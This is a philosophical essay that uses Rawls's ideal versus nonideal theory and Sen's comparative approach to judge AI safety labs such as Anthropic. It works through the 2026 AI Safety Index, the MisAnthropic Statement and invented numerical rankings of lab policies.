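# Ideal and Nonideal Theory as a Way of Judging AI Safety Labs

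## The two distinctions and the companies they are applied to

In political philosophy, ideal theory is an account of what justice or right conduct requires when everyone complies and conditions are favourable, and nonideal theory is an account of what to do when others do not comply or conditions are unfavourable. The American philosopher John Rawls drew this distinction in 1971 with whole societies in mind. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen later drew a related distinction between describing perfect justice and ranking the options people actually have. Both distinctions bear on the newer problem of how to judge a company that builds very powerful artificial intelligence and says it does so for the sake of safety.

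Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, received two such judgments in 2026. In July, seven experts graded nine AI companies for the *AI Safety Index* (2026) of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. They used 37 indicators, ranging from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers, and ranked Anthropic first with 2.66 out of 4.3. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition led by another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, published *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026), which includes the line "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed it by November 24, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

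Some of the same people stand behind both verdicts. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, and Anthony Aguirre, who runs it, both signed the statement. So did David Krueger, who sat on the grading panel. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell what Krueger gave Anthropic. The panel's evidence also stopped at June 3, and people may have changed their minds since. But the two verdicts are consistent, because the panel graded against absolute standards, not on a curve, and the highest grade was a C+. Anthropic got a D+ for existential safety, the domain that covers a company's plans for preventing the worst outcomes. The Future of Life Institute wrote that even the strongest companies are far from adequate. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) had likewise argued in October, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, that a company can be the best of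 the available options and still be "insufficient to meet the moment".

In *‘Not a safe AI company’*, Ana Maria Constantin (2026) reports that the organisers also accuse Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while selling that prospect to investors, weakening its safety policy in February, and lobbying to weaken safety bills. Part of this is a charge of false advertising, which is a separate matter from safety, since even a fairly safe company could be guilty of it if it claimed to be very safe.

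### Rawls's distinction

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls worked out principles for a society on two assumptions. The first is that everyone does what justice demands of them, which Rawls called strict compliance and later writers mostly call full compliance. The second is that natural and historical conditions are favourable, meaning that the society has developed enough, economically and socially, to make justice achievable. In *Ideal vs. Non-ideal Theory* (2012), Laura Valentini explains that nonideal theory covers cases where either or both assumptions fail. Under partial compliance, some agents do their part and others don't. For example, ideal theory covers how much tax a person owes when everybody pays, but that answer doesn't determine what the person should do when half the neighbours cheat, which is a question for nonideal theory.

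Rawls thought ideal theory had to come first, and gave two reasons. In *A Theory of Justice*, he granted that injustice poses the more pressing problems, but held that ideal theory is "the only basis for the systematic grasp" of them. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he described nonideal theory as working out how to reach a long-term goal, usually in gradual steps, and wrote that it "lacks an objective, an aim" until someone has identified the ideal, at least in outline.

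A reader can accept one of these reasons without the other. Someone might recognise a fraud without a theory of the ideal market, and still want one before deciding which reforms to press for. Applied to AI companies, Rawls's view would be that before saying what Anthropic should do next year, a critic needs at least a sketch of how AI development would go if every company and government did its part.

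### Three contrasts under one name

Philosophers who argue about ideal theory often mean different things by the term. Valentini separated three contrasts that are all called ideal versus nonideal theory, and each raises a different question about a lab.

The contrast between full and partial compliance is about duties, which for a lab means what it owes when its rivals are not doing their part. Following the philosopher David Miller, Valentini lists three answers (exactly your fair share, more than it, or less) and uses invented cases to show that none of them is always right. Sandra is rich, lives in an unjust society, and could lift many more people out of poverty by giving more than her share without sacrificing much, so she probably should. Jason could join a protest that will free an unjustly convicted activist if enough people come, but nobody else is coming and going alone would only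 earn him enemies, so it isn't obvious that he must go. Valentini tentatively suggests that people ought to do what is reasonably within their power, but admits that "reasonably" still needs to be defined much more precisely. A lab that pays for extra testing is in something like Sandra's position, since the tests are worth having whatever its rivals do. A lab that halts training alone might be in Jason's, though that depends on whether anyone would follow.

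Utopian and realistic theories differ over how much principles of justice should depend on facts. G. A. Cohen, at the utopian end, held that they don't depend on facts, and that their main purpose is to tell us what to think. Rawls took into account a few facts about the human condition, such as moderate scarcity and limited altruism. Political realists want to take into account far more, including selfishness, corruption and the existing distribution of power. Valentini illustrates the problem with an example about charity. Suppose justice demands that the wealthy give away 60 percent of their income. They will probably ignore a rule requiring that much. They might obey a rule requiring 1 percent, but anyone who thinks this is all that justice demands will lose sight of how badly the wealthy are behaving.

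Critics of a lab have to decide which facts about the AI industry their standard may take as given. If they treat commercial competition as fixed, they will set a standard that a competing company can meet, but they may stop noticing the harm competition does. They can measure the full shortfall if they assume there is no competition, though the resulting standard will be poor advice for any one manager. Valentini thinks no general rule determines how realistic a standard should be. A standard for measuring failure should leave out people's bad conduct, while a prescription that people are likely to follow has to take some of it into account.

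Applying the contrast between end-state and transitional theory to a lab means asking where AI development ought to end up and whether the company is helping to get it there. Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal AI law shows why this can be hard to answer. Mowshowitz judged the draft stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Even if they agreed about every clause in the draft, someone who thinks regulation should end with one strong national regulator might accept the loss of state law, while someone who expects the states to do most of the regulating would not.

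A position on one contrast doesn't settle the others. The index panel held all nine companies to the same standards regardless of size or country. That is a decision about realism, and it doesn't determine what one company should do while the others fall short.

### Sen's approaches and three forms of verdict

Sen's distinction, from *The Idea of Justice* (2009), is closest to the contrast between end state and transition. Sen calls a theory transcendental if it identifies perfect justice and does not rank imperfect arrangements, and prefers a comparative approach, which ranks feasible arrangements as better or worse. Valentini (2010), in *A Paradigm Shift in Theorizing about Justice?*, contrasts the form "society X is perfectly just if and only if…" with "society X is more just than society Y if…". She also points out that "transcendental" is an unfortunate word because it suggests something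 beyond human reach, which Rawls's just society is not supposed to be. Sen holds that comparisons don't require a picture of perfect justice, a claim that Zofia Stemplowska (2014), in *Sen's Modest Justice*, considers overstated.

Sen's distinction gives two forms of verdict on a lab. "Perfect" means that the lab does everything an ideal standard demands. "Better than" means that it does better than a named alternative, which may be a rival company or a different course the lab could have taken. Most public argument about AI companies also uses a threshold verdict, "good enough", which means that the lab meets a stated standard short of perfection.

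The index scores can illustrate the logic if we assume that they measure safety exactly. Let s(x) be the score of company x. A company is perfect if s(x) = 4.3, better than company y if s(x) > s(y), and good enough if s(x) ≥ t, where t is a chosen threshold. Anthropic, with 2.66, is better than OpenAI, with 2.28, but whether it is good enough depends on t. Three of the nine companies pass if t is 2.0, a C, and none passes if t is 3.0, a B. Changing t does not change the order of the companies. If a tenth company were added with a score of 3.5, Anthropic would drop to second place without becoming less safe.

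The sensible reading of "not a safe AI company" is "not safe enough", since it is too obvious to need 1,000 signatures that Anthropic isn't perfectly safe. Read this way, the statement doesn't compare Anthropic with other companies, so a defender can't rebut it by saying that Anthropic is safer than its rivals, and a critic can't use it to show that Anthropic doesn't deserve first place.

The signatories don't say what counts as safe enough, and they may not agree. They include Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about superintelligent AI, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. These two are unlikely to share a picture of the perfect lab. They might not share a threshold either, in which case they signed the same sentence with different standards in mind. Mowshowitz is more explicit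 that the answer depends on how hard one thinks the safety problems are. Anthropic looks great to someone who thinks they are difficult but within reach of its methods, but things look grim for every company if the problems are thought to go well beyond that.

### Why safety-motivated companies build

A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the most capable level. Those that say they are motivated by safety have to explain why they build a technology they believe might be catastrophic. Anthropic calls its decision to do so "a calculated bet", arguing that powerful AI is coming regardless, so it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. kouteiheika, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, quoted that passage to attack it, pointing to military uses of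 the technology and arguing that the real danger is a monopoly of AI by the rich and powerful.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, adds an argument about influence in a reply to a critic, which Mowshowitz reprinted. He says that Anthropic raises the standard for the whole industry by showing that a company can build the technology responsibly, and that this "race to the top" works far better from the frontier than from behind it. The bet could succeed even if no rival ever copied Anthropic, because a careful company would at least be present when it mattered, but the race to the top depends on rivals copying Anthropic's safeguards and not only its speed.

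Of the three verdicts, the bet is an argument for "better than". It compares two courses open to the same company, taking part and standing aside, and concludes that taking part is better. Even if that is right, it doesn't follow that the company is good enough, or that its particular way of taking part is the best one open to it. The argument also depends heavily on the word "regardless", which is a prediction about what everyone else will do. This makes the bet an argument about partial compliance, and if each developer builds because the others will, each helps make the others' prediction true.

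### Where the comparison with a society breaks down

Rawls's principles concern basic liberties, fair opportunity and economic inequality. As Valentini notes in the paper on Sen, they apply to a society's most fundamental institutions, not to individual behaviour. Rawls did not write them for companies, and they don't cover how to test a language model, so only the questions carry over to a lab, with some adjustment.

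The largest difference is that a society can't decide to have no basic institutions, such as a legal system, whereas a company can decide not to build frontier AI, or can close. Whether a lab should exist at all is therefore a practical question. A league table of labs doesn't address it, since every company in the table is already building frontier AI.

Compliance is also a different problem for a frontier developer. In *A Theory of Justice*, the people who might fail to comply live under the institutions Rawls describes, but a developer worries mostly about failures by rivals and governments over which it has no authority. *The Law of Peoples* is a closer model because Rawls considers there how decent states should deal with states that break the rules.

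People are born into a society's basic institutions and can't easily leave them, which is one reason philosophers judge those institutions so strictly. The comparison with AI companies holds for catastrophic risk, even though customers can easily leave a company. A catastrophe caused by Claude would also harm people who had never used it, so nobody can escape that risk by not being a customer.

The part of Rawls's method that transfers most easily is the idea that the same principle can require different arrangements in different circumstances. Valentini's example is affirmative action, which fair opportunity may require in a society full of racial prejudice and would forbid in one without it. Similarly, a lab in a cooperative industry might share all its research with everyone, while a lab with careless rivals might have good reason to hold some back. Marking the second lab down for every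 difference from the first would sometimes penalise it for doing the right thing.

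## Whether comparing labs requires a picture of the perfect lab

Rawls held that reformers need at least an outline of the ideal before they can say which changes to press for. Sen disagreed in a 2006 article, *What Do We Want from a Theory of Justice?*, a 2008 lecture, *The Idea of Justice*, and a 2009 book of the same name. According to the book, an account of the fully just society is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for choosing among policies or institutions. If that holds for AI companies too, a critic can rank two labs without knowing what the perfect lab would be like, and knowing it wouldn't be enough to rank them.

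The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns (2010), in *Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice*, agrees with Sen that a picture of perfection isn't enough to guide choices, but argues that we still need one.

### Ranking two labs without a third

Sen argues mostly by example that comparing options doesn't require a picture of the ideal. Knowing that the *Mona Lisa* is the best picture in the world doesn't help someone choose between a Picasso and a Dalí. Nobody uses the fact that Everest is the tallest mountain to find out whether Kilimanjaro is taller than Mount McKinley. More generally, Sen sees no reason why judging whether x is better than y should require knowing that some other thing, z, is the best of all.

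In the lecture, Sen compares the United States of the time, where more than 40 million people had no medical insurance, with an otherwise identical United States where everyone has it. A theory that only sorts societies into "just" and "not just" would call both "not just", because neither is perfectly just, although one is plainly better. Sen makes a similar point about slavery in the book. The abolitionists didn't think that ending slavery would make the world perfectly just, and they didn't have to agree on what a perfectly just society would look like before they could fight slavery.

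Suppose two labs are alike except that one lets outside experts test its models for dangerous abilities before release. Almost anyone who cares about safety would prefer that lab. They could agree on this even if they disagreed about whether the perfect lab would belong to the public or be a small private company. Someone who believes that nobody should build frontier AI at all could agree too. That person thinks no perfect frontier lab exists, and so has no ideal to measure the two labs against, but can still tell which is worse.

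Valentini accepts this part of Sen's argument but thinks it proves very little. Other things equal, a society that arrests people arbitrarily is more unjust than one that doesn't, and people can see that without an account of perfect justice or a comparative theory. They turn to theories of justice when their intuitions are shaky or when they disagree. Valentini's examples are whether a society that arbitrarily arrests some of its citizens is more unjust than one that leaves some of them destitute, and whether a society with the death penalty is more unjust than one that has abolished it but suffers far more serious crime.

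Comparisons of real labs are nearly always of this harder kind, because real labs differ in many respects at once. Anyone who turns the 37 indicators of the *AI Safety Index* into a single grade has to decide how much each one counts. So Valentini is right that Sen's easy cases give a critic little help. They refute the claim that every comparison needs an ideal, but they don't show what the hard comparisons need.

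### Measuring distance from the perfect lab

One suggestion is that critics should rank labs by how close they come to the perfect one. If this worked, a picture of the perfect lab would be useful even to someone who only wanted to compare labs, because the ranking would follow from it.

Sen argues that we can't rank imperfect societies using only a description of the ideal one. Societies can fall short in different areas, and in different ways within each area, so someone has to weigh these faults against one another. In Rawls's theory, for example, a society can violate any of several liberties or distribute goods unfairly. A description of a society with none of these faults doesn't show which fault is worse.

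Suppose we score labs from 0 to 10 on two measures: security, meaning how well they protect their models from theft, and candour, meaning how much they tell the public about the risks of those models. The perfect lab scores 10 on both. Lab A scores 9 on security and 3 on candour, and lab B scores 6 on security and 5 on candour. Lab A is therefore 1 point short of the ideal on security and 7 points short on candour, while lab B is 4 points short on security and 5 on candour.

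The simplest way to measure each lab's distance from the ideal is to add up its shortfalls, which gives 1 + 7 = 8 for lab A and 4 + 5 = 9 for lab B, so lab A is closer. Another way is to plot the labs on a graph and use Pythagoras's theorem to find the straight-line distance from each to the ideal. That gives √(1² + 7²) = √50 ≈ 7.07 for lab A and √(4² + 5²) = √41 ≈ 6.40 for lab B, so lab B is closer. A critic who looks only at each lab's worst failing would also favour lab B.

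| Measure of distance from (10, 10) | Lab A (9, 3) | Lab B (6, 5) | Closer lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the shortfalls | 8 | 9 | A |
| Straight line | 7.07 | 6.40 | B |
| Largest single shortfall | 7 | 5 | B |

These measures reflect different opinions about labs. Straight-line distance squares the shortfalls, so one very bad failing counts for more than two moderate ones that add up to the same total. Someone who uses it is therefore assuming that excellent security can't easily make up for a terrible record on candour. We can't find out whether that is true by studying the perfect lab more closely, because critics who disagree about it can have exactly the same perfect lab in mind.

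Even if everyone agrees to add the shortfalls, the ranking also depends on the weights. Let w be the share of the total weight that goes to security, so that 1 − w goes to candour. Lab A's weighted shortfall is w + 7(1 − w) = 7 − 6w, and lab B's is 4w + 5(1 − w) = 5 − w. Lab A is closer to the ideal when 7 − 6w < 5 − w, or w > 0.4. A critic who gives security half the weight will therefore put lab A first, while one who gives it a third will put lab B first.

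Even when adding up the shortfalls is the right method, we don't need the perfect lab to rank the two labs. A lab's total shortfall is 20 minus its total score, so the lab with the higher score has the smaller shortfall. Lab A scores 12 in total and lab B scores 11, so A ranks higher either way.

The philosopher Evan Riley, in *Against Sen Against Rawls on Justice*, agrees that a theory of the just society doesn't rank societies by itself, but replies that no theory does, not even a comparative one, until somebody adds facts about the societies. This is correct, but adding facts to an ideal isn't always enough to rank labs. In the example above, we know the ideal and all the scores and still can't say which lab is better, so we must be missing something other than facts about the labs.

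Sen's other objection to distance is that the option most similar to the ideal may not be the best one available. A person who likes red wine best might prefer white wine to a mixture of the two, even though the mixture is more like red wine. The same can happen with safety practices. Suppose that the perfect lab gives copies of its models to many outside researchers, who all guard them well. Now compare two labs with poor security, one that keeps its models to itself and one that gives copies to fifty research groups whose security is equally poor. The second lab resembles the perfect lab in one more respect, but its models can be stolen from fifty more places, so it may well be the more dangerous of the two. Economists call the general result the theory of the second best. When one condition of an optimum can't be met, meeting more of the others can make things worse.

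### A criterion and a blueprint

Comparing mountains is easy because everyone already agrees to compare their heights. Emmanuelle Benicourt (2010), in *Unlocatable Justice*, a review of Sen's book, points out that justice has no such agreed measure. Much of the argument about justice is over whether to measure liberty, collective happiness, or something else. Benicourt cites John Stuart Mill's view that a standard is what makes comparison possible.

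Sen could point out that people compare paintings without an agreed measure, but it usually doesn't matter much if two museum visitors have different favourites. A public verdict on a lab is supposed to convince people who don't already share the critic's tastes, so the critic has to say what makes one lab better than another.

A blueprint describes the perfect lab, including who owns it, what rules it follows and how it protects its models. A criterion, by contrast, is a rule for telling which of two labs is better. In the simplest case, it is a function v that gives each lab a value, and lab A is better than lab B if v(A) > v(B).

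If v has a highest value, it also picks out a blueprint, the possible lab z with that value. But knowing z isn't enough to recover v, because many functions give the same lab their highest value. For example, adding the shortfalls from (10, 10) and measuring the straight-line distance to it both put (10, 10) first, but they rank labs A and B differently.

A criterion doesn't have to define a best possible lab, either. Suppose less risk is always better, and a lab can bring its risk as close to zero as it likes but never to zero. Then a better lab is always possible, so there is no perfect lab, but we can still compare any two. Sen similarly notes in the lecture that a series of comparisons is only sure to lead to a best option if the ranking is complete and consistent and the list of options is finite.

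Valentini's main reply to Sen is that Rawls offered principles. These can require different institutions in different societies, as the affirmative action example showed, so they are much closer to a criterion for judging institutions than to a blueprint. Sen, however, writes as though Rawls had described a perfect set of institutions and asked real societies to resemble it.

Rawls's principles of justice also supply part of the measure needed to make comparisons. He puts them in a strict order, with basic liberties first, then fair equality of opportunity, and then the difference principle, which allows economic inequalities only if they work to the greatest benefit of the worst off. So a society that violates basic liberties is more unjust than one that respects them, however unequal the second society's incomes are. Valentini notes that Sen himself admits the difference principle gives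 grounds for ranking.

Riley tests this on three imaginary societies. One has racist laws, corruption and extreme inequality. Another protects the basic liberties, but its poorest members are worse off than they could be. The third protects those liberties equally well, and its poorest members are better off. Someone who accepts Rawls's principles can rank the third society first and the racist one last. Riley adds that without the theory we might not know how to rank the two societies that protect liberty. The difference principle in particular can't be applied, or even understood, without comparing feasible arrangements.

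A similar rule for labs might put security first and use candour only to break ties. Under that rule, lab A wins by 9 to 6. If candour came first, lab B would win by 5 to 3. Both rules rank the labs without reference to a perfect one. Like Rawls's theory, though, they would leave some hard cases open. Valentini concedes that Rawls doesn't say how to trade one basic liberty against another, and putting security first doesn't settle whether to worry more about foreign hackers or dishonest employees.

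Valentini and Riley show that Rawls's theory is useful for comparisons, which Sen had denied, but its usefulness comes from the order of its principles. Without that order, the principles would still describe the same perfect society, one with equal liberties, fair opportunities and the best achievable position for the poor, but they would rank far fewer imperfect societies. The objection therefore doesn't refute Sen's narrower claim that a description of perfection doesn't produce a ranking.

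Robeyns gives two welfare states as an example of a hard comparison. One has low taxes, little protection for workers and many working poor. The other has high taxes, a decent minimum wage and more long-term unemployment. Which is more just depends partly on whether it is worse to be poor or to be trapped in unemployment, and Robeyns observes that people who argue about this appeal to principles such as equality of opportunity. She calls these principles transcendental and concludes that comparison requires them.

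Similarly, a critic choosing between Labs A and B has to say what candour is for. If its purpose is to let outsiders catch dangers that the lab has missed, a score of 3 is alarming, and we should also ask how anyone established the 9 for security. If candour is mainly a courtesy to the public, security should count for much more. A critic can choose weights for these reasons without having any view about the perfect lab. Robeyns allows that her principles may be vague, incomplete and open to dispute, so she is mostly defending the need for criteria. She also argues that reformers without a destination may make improvements that lead to a dead end, but this concerns planning over many years more than comparing two labs today.

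Using criteria brings back a difficulty that Sen raised against ideals. In the book, three children quarrel over a flute. Anne is the only one who can play it, Bob is so poor that he has no other toys, and Carla made it. Each has a serious and impartial argument, and Sen doubts that we can choose among them without some arbitrariness. Sen tells the story to show that people may never agree on what a perfectly just society would be. But the children's quarrel is about which of three available options is best, so it casts just as much doubt on whether people can agree about comparisons. Riley makes this objection, arguing that if principles of justice really do conflict, there may be no grounds for even rough comparative judgments.

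Sen's discussion of the invasion of Iraq shows that Riley's worry is justified in some cases but not in others. People opposed the invasion for several reasons, and Sen argues that if every defensible criterion implies that it was a huge mistake, nobody has to decide which criterion matters most. Similarly, if lab A beat lab B on both security and candour, the weights given to those two criteria would not affect which lab ranked higher. When the criteria conflict, some pairs of labs may have to go unranked, but a ranking with gaps can still be useful.

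### Knowing when there is nothing left to fix

In the working paper, Valentini also says that, apart from comparison, we need an account of full justice to establish "when a society is really just". On a utilitarian view, there is no point at which a society is fully just, because total happiness can always increase, but on other views there is a cut-off beyond which it makes no sense to speak of a society becoming more just. If there is a cut-off, knowing where it is helps people decide whether to press for changes or protect what they have.

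Some of a lab's duties have a point at which they are fully met, but others don't. If a lab has promised to publish the results of certain tests, it fully keeps the promise by publishing all of them. But a lab can nearly always make its models a little harder to steal, so "perfect" security may have no clear meaning. This is a reason to doubt that there is a single point at which a whole lab counts as perfect.

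Robeyns gives a related reason for wanting a standard of perfection, that people sometimes claim to have reached it. Many citizens of liberal societies believe that men and women already enjoy full gender justice. Robeyns argues that to show they are wrong, a critic needs principles for judging when a society is gender just. Under the post, a commenter called soru replied that it would be enough to ask whether the claim is about the real world. That question gives a good reason to doubt the claim, but it doesn't identify what is still wrong. If an executive claimed that a lab's whistleblowers had complete protection, a useful critic would have to say what complete protection includes, such as whether it covers former employees. The critic would need an ideal of whistleblower protection, but could remain undecided about everything else a perfect lab would do. To assess a claim that the lab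 is safe enough, the critic would need a threshold instead.

Comparing two labs on a single feature can require an ideal for that feature, even though we can tell which of two mountains is taller without an ideal height. More disclosure, for example, isn't always better, since a lab that published everything it knew about its models might teach criminals how to get around its safeguards. Suppose the best score on our candour scale is 7. A lab that scores 6 then does better on candour than one that scores 9, though it would do worse if the best score were 10. Moving the ideal to (10, 7) also changes the straight-line ranking of labs A and B. Their distances from the ideal become √17 ≈ 4.12 and √20 ≈ 4.47, so lab A ranks higher.

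Sen could reply that this is only a fact about the criterion, under which the value of disclosure rises up to 7 and then falls. But a critic can't state that criterion without saying where the peak is. Sen's claim that comparing two options has no analytical connection with identifying the best one is therefore too strong for features that a lab can have too much of. The critic needs an estimate of the right amount of disclosure, though this is much less than a full description of the perfect lab.

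### Ideals that belong to the judge

Another line of criticism places the ideal in the person making the comparison. In *Transcendental vs. Comparative Approaches to Justice*, Ege, Igersheim and Le Chapelain (2012) examine the work of Rawls, Sen and the Marquis de Condorcet, the eighteenth-century mathematician whom Sen counts as a forerunner. They find that none of the three belongs exclusively to the transcendental or the comparative tradition, and argue that the metaranking, a concept from Sen's work in the 1970s, can reconcile the two.

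A metaranking is a ranking of rankings. Suppose one critic ranks labs by the sum of their shortfalls, another by straight-line distance, and a third by how much they pay the critic for consulting. A metaranking would order these three rankings by how well good reasons support them, and the one based on consulting fees would come last. If a ranking deserves to come first, it is the one an ideally fair judge would adopt. On this view, comparison has a transcendental element after all, even if nobody describes a perfect lab.

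Sen could give a good answer by applying his original argument to the ways of ranking labs. We can see that ranking labs by their security is better than ranking them by their consulting fees without knowing the best possible way to rank them, and there might not be one.

Sen could also accept that people bring ideals to their judgements without conceding that they need a picture of a perfect society. In *Values and justice*, Sen (2012) says that the diagnosis of justice must ultimately depend on our values. A person can value honesty and judge companies by it without having worked out how a perfectly honest company would be organised.

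The harder question is where the values come from. Sen relies on public reasoning, in which people from many backgrounds examine one another's arguments. Keith Dowding, in *What is the Idea of Justice?*, replies that deliberation will promote justice only if it follows Enlightenment principles of reason, and that these are universal in the same way as transcendental theories. Valentini makes a similar point about equality, using the example of people who believe that women are inferior to men. Giving their view equal standing in public reasoning would leave positions that nobody can reconcile, while excluding it would mean assuming the moral equality of persons from the start.

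A public discussion of AI labs would also need assumptions of this kind, for example that harm to people who have never used a company's products counts as much as harm to its customers. Dowding and Valentini are right that some commitments have to stay fixed. But these commitments limit which criteria are acceptable, and we can infer almost nothing from them about how a perfect lab would be run.

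Benicourt's complaint that Sen leaves too much to debate has more force in practice, because a critic who has to publish a verdict on a lab this year can't wait for the public to finish reasoning and must choose weights and defend them. A company that dislikes the verdict can fairly ask what the critic measured, how much each thing counted and why, and, where a lab can do too much as well as too little, how much would have been right. It would be unfair to dismiss the verdict because the critic has never described a perfect lab, since the critic could be right that a rival protects its models better without knowing what a perfect lab would look like.

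## How to rank a lab's conduct against feasible alternatives

Different critics will probably choose different weights. Sen handles such disagreement, as in his example of the invasion of Iraq, by keeping only the rankings that every reasonable set of weights supports. This produces a partial ordering, which leaves some pairs of options unranked.

Sen was working on incomplete comparisons long before he criticised Rawls. Gilardone (2011) recounts in *Rawls' influence and counter-influence on Sen* that the economist Lionel Robbins, in 1938, called comparisons of different people's welfare unscientific because nobody can verify them. Sen objected in 1970 that Robbins had ignored the difference between some comparability and total comparability, and worked out a range of positions in between.

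In 1974, Sen examined two rules for deciding whether to transfer income from one person to another, and they show how a partial ordering can arise. The utilitarian rule supports the transfer if the recipient gains more welfare than the giver loses. A rule inspired by Rawls supports it if the recipient is the worst-off person. If the recipient is the worst off and also gains more than the giver loses, both rules support the transfer, so someone who can't choose between them can still recommend it. If the worst-off person would gain less than the giver loses, the rules conflict, and someone undecided between them can't make a recommendation.

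To apply this to a lab, a critic lists the courses of action open to it, chooses criteria, and scores each option on them. The critic then decides which ways of weighting the criteria are reasonable and keeps only the rankings that hold under all of them.

### Four policies for one lab

Suppose a lab at the frontier has four options. It can keep its present policy. It can adopt a stricter one, with longer testing and firmer rules about when to halt, and still compete at the frontier. It can drop behind the frontier and train only models weaker than its rivals' best. Or it can keep its present policy and also lobby against binding safety rules.

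The critic uses three criteria: how little direct risk the lab's own models pose, how far the lab moves other companies and governments towards safety, and how much useful safety research it does. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 10, where higher is better.

| Option | Low direct risk | Influence on others | Safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present policy | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| Stricter policy | 5 | 6 | 7 |
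| Staying behind the frontier | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Present policy plus lobbying | 3 | 5 | 6 |

Staying behind scores well on direct risk because weaker models can do less harm. But rivals and governments pay less attention to a lab that trails, and its researchers can't study the most capable systems. Lobbying lowers the lab's influence score by two points and doesn't change its other scores.

Let w be the weight on low direct risk. Suppose reasonable people set w anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 and split the rest equally between influence and research, giving each (1 − w)/2. The present policy's total is then 3w + (7 + 6)(1 − w)/2 = 6.5 − 3.5w. The other totals are calculated the same way.

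| Option | Total | w = 0.2 | w = 0.4 | w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter policy | 6.5 − 1.5w | 6.2 | 5.9 | 5.6 |
| Present policy | 6.5 − 3.5w | 5.8 | 5.1 | 4.4 |
| Present policy plus lobbying | 5.5 − 2.5w | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Staying behind the frontier | 4 + 3w | 4.6 | 5.2 | 5.8 |

Each total is linear in w, so an option that is ahead at both 0.2 and 0.6 is ahead everywhere in between. The stricter policy beats the present one by 2w, which is at least 0.4 points. The present policy beats the present policy plus lobbying by 1 − w, which is also at least 0.4 points. The critic keeps these rankings because they hold under all the admitted weights.

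Staying behind ranks last at w = 0.2 and first at w = 0.6. As w rises, it overtakes the lobbying option at about 0.27, the present policy at about 0.38 and the stricter policy at about 0.56. All three crossings fall inside the range, so staying behind can't be ranked against any of the other options.

A defender of the lab might use a weight of 0.2 and an opponent 0.6. The opponent's favourite option is the defender's least favourite, and they disagree about whether the lab should be at the frontier. But they agree that the stricter policy is better than the present one and that the lobbying makes things worse, so they can both fault the lab today for not being stricter.

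### Choosing when nothing is best

An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every other one. It is maximal if no available option is better. A partial ordering can have maximal options but no optimal one. Gray, in *Optimization and Maximization*, a set of university slides on Sen's theory, writes the maximal options in a list S as

M(S, ≻) = {x ∈ S | for all y ∈ S: y ⊁ x},

where ≻ means "is strictly better than". In the lab's case, nothing is optimal, because the only option that beats the present policy is itself unranked against staying behind. The stricter policy and staying behind are both maximal. The present policy isn't, with or without the lobbying.

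Unranked options behave differently from tied ones. Gray imagines someone who can't rank saving a human life against winning a sum of money, or against winning a larger sum. If the life and the smaller sum were exactly equal in value, the larger sum would have to be better than the life. The lab's options have the same structure. The stricter policy is better than the present one but not better than staying behind, so staying behind can't be tied with the present policy.

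People may have to choose before they have finished judging. *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (Sen 1997) calls this "decisional inescapability". Buridan's ass starves between two haystacks because it can't decide which is better, although either would have been a maximal choice and starving is worse than both. A lab that postpones its decision until there is a complete ranking keeps its present policy in the meantime, even though it already has reason to reject that policy.

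In *Reason and Justice*, a 2016 lecture, Sen argues that reasoning about a choice can be complete without identifying the best option. Some gaps in a ranking would close with better information, for example about how much attention rivals give to a lab that trails them. Other gaps might remain even if everyone agreed on the facts, because people would still disagree about how much influence is worth. In *The importance of incompleteness*, Sen argues that theories of choice should allow for incomplete preferences.

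Maximality, though, rules out only the options that another option on the list clearly beats. A critic who wants to choose between the stricter policy and staying behind will have to defend a narrower range of weights.

### Rivals and the lab's own options

The alternatives so far have all been things that one lab could do, but public arguments about AI companies more often compare a lab with other labs. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and said that some other labs "clearly disregard safety and societal impact", according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. The *AI Safety Index* also ranks labs against their rivals.

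A lab can come first in that comparison and still do badly against its own options. Suppose the lab in the example, which now scores (3, 7, 6), has a large rival that scores (2, 6, 4) and a small one that scores (2, 2, 3). The lab beats both on every criterion, so it comes first whatever the weights. But it is doing worse than it could, because it has passed up the stricter policy.

A lab can also come last while doing the best it can. Suppose the small rival has few staff and little money, and its only other option would score (1, 2, 2). It comes last of the three labs, but someone who criticised it for that would be blaming it for its circumstances.

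Comparing a lab with other labs helps people who are choosing between them, such as an engineer with three job offers or a customer choosing a model. A lab's directors can only change their own lab's conduct, so they need to compare it with what else the lab could do. Critics who want the lab to change need the same comparison. Telling them that other labs are worse doesn't answer their criticism, because the rivals' behaviour isn't one of the lab's options.

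A rival's conduct can be evidence of which alternatives are feasible for a lab. If a competitor of similar size and income gives outside testers more access, the lab can less plausibly claim that it couldn't afford to do the same.

### What Amodei and Calvin were comparing

In October 2026, a draft AI law that Anthropic was circulating to lawmakers leaked, setting off a public argument about the company's record. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, and argued that it might make the release of a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now.

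Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended Anthropic's draft bill in a statement reprinted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino said that the draft translated the company's published proposals into legal language, left out some things Anthropic wanted, and could be improved. Mowshowitz replied that when people circulate a bill, they are asking for what is in it.

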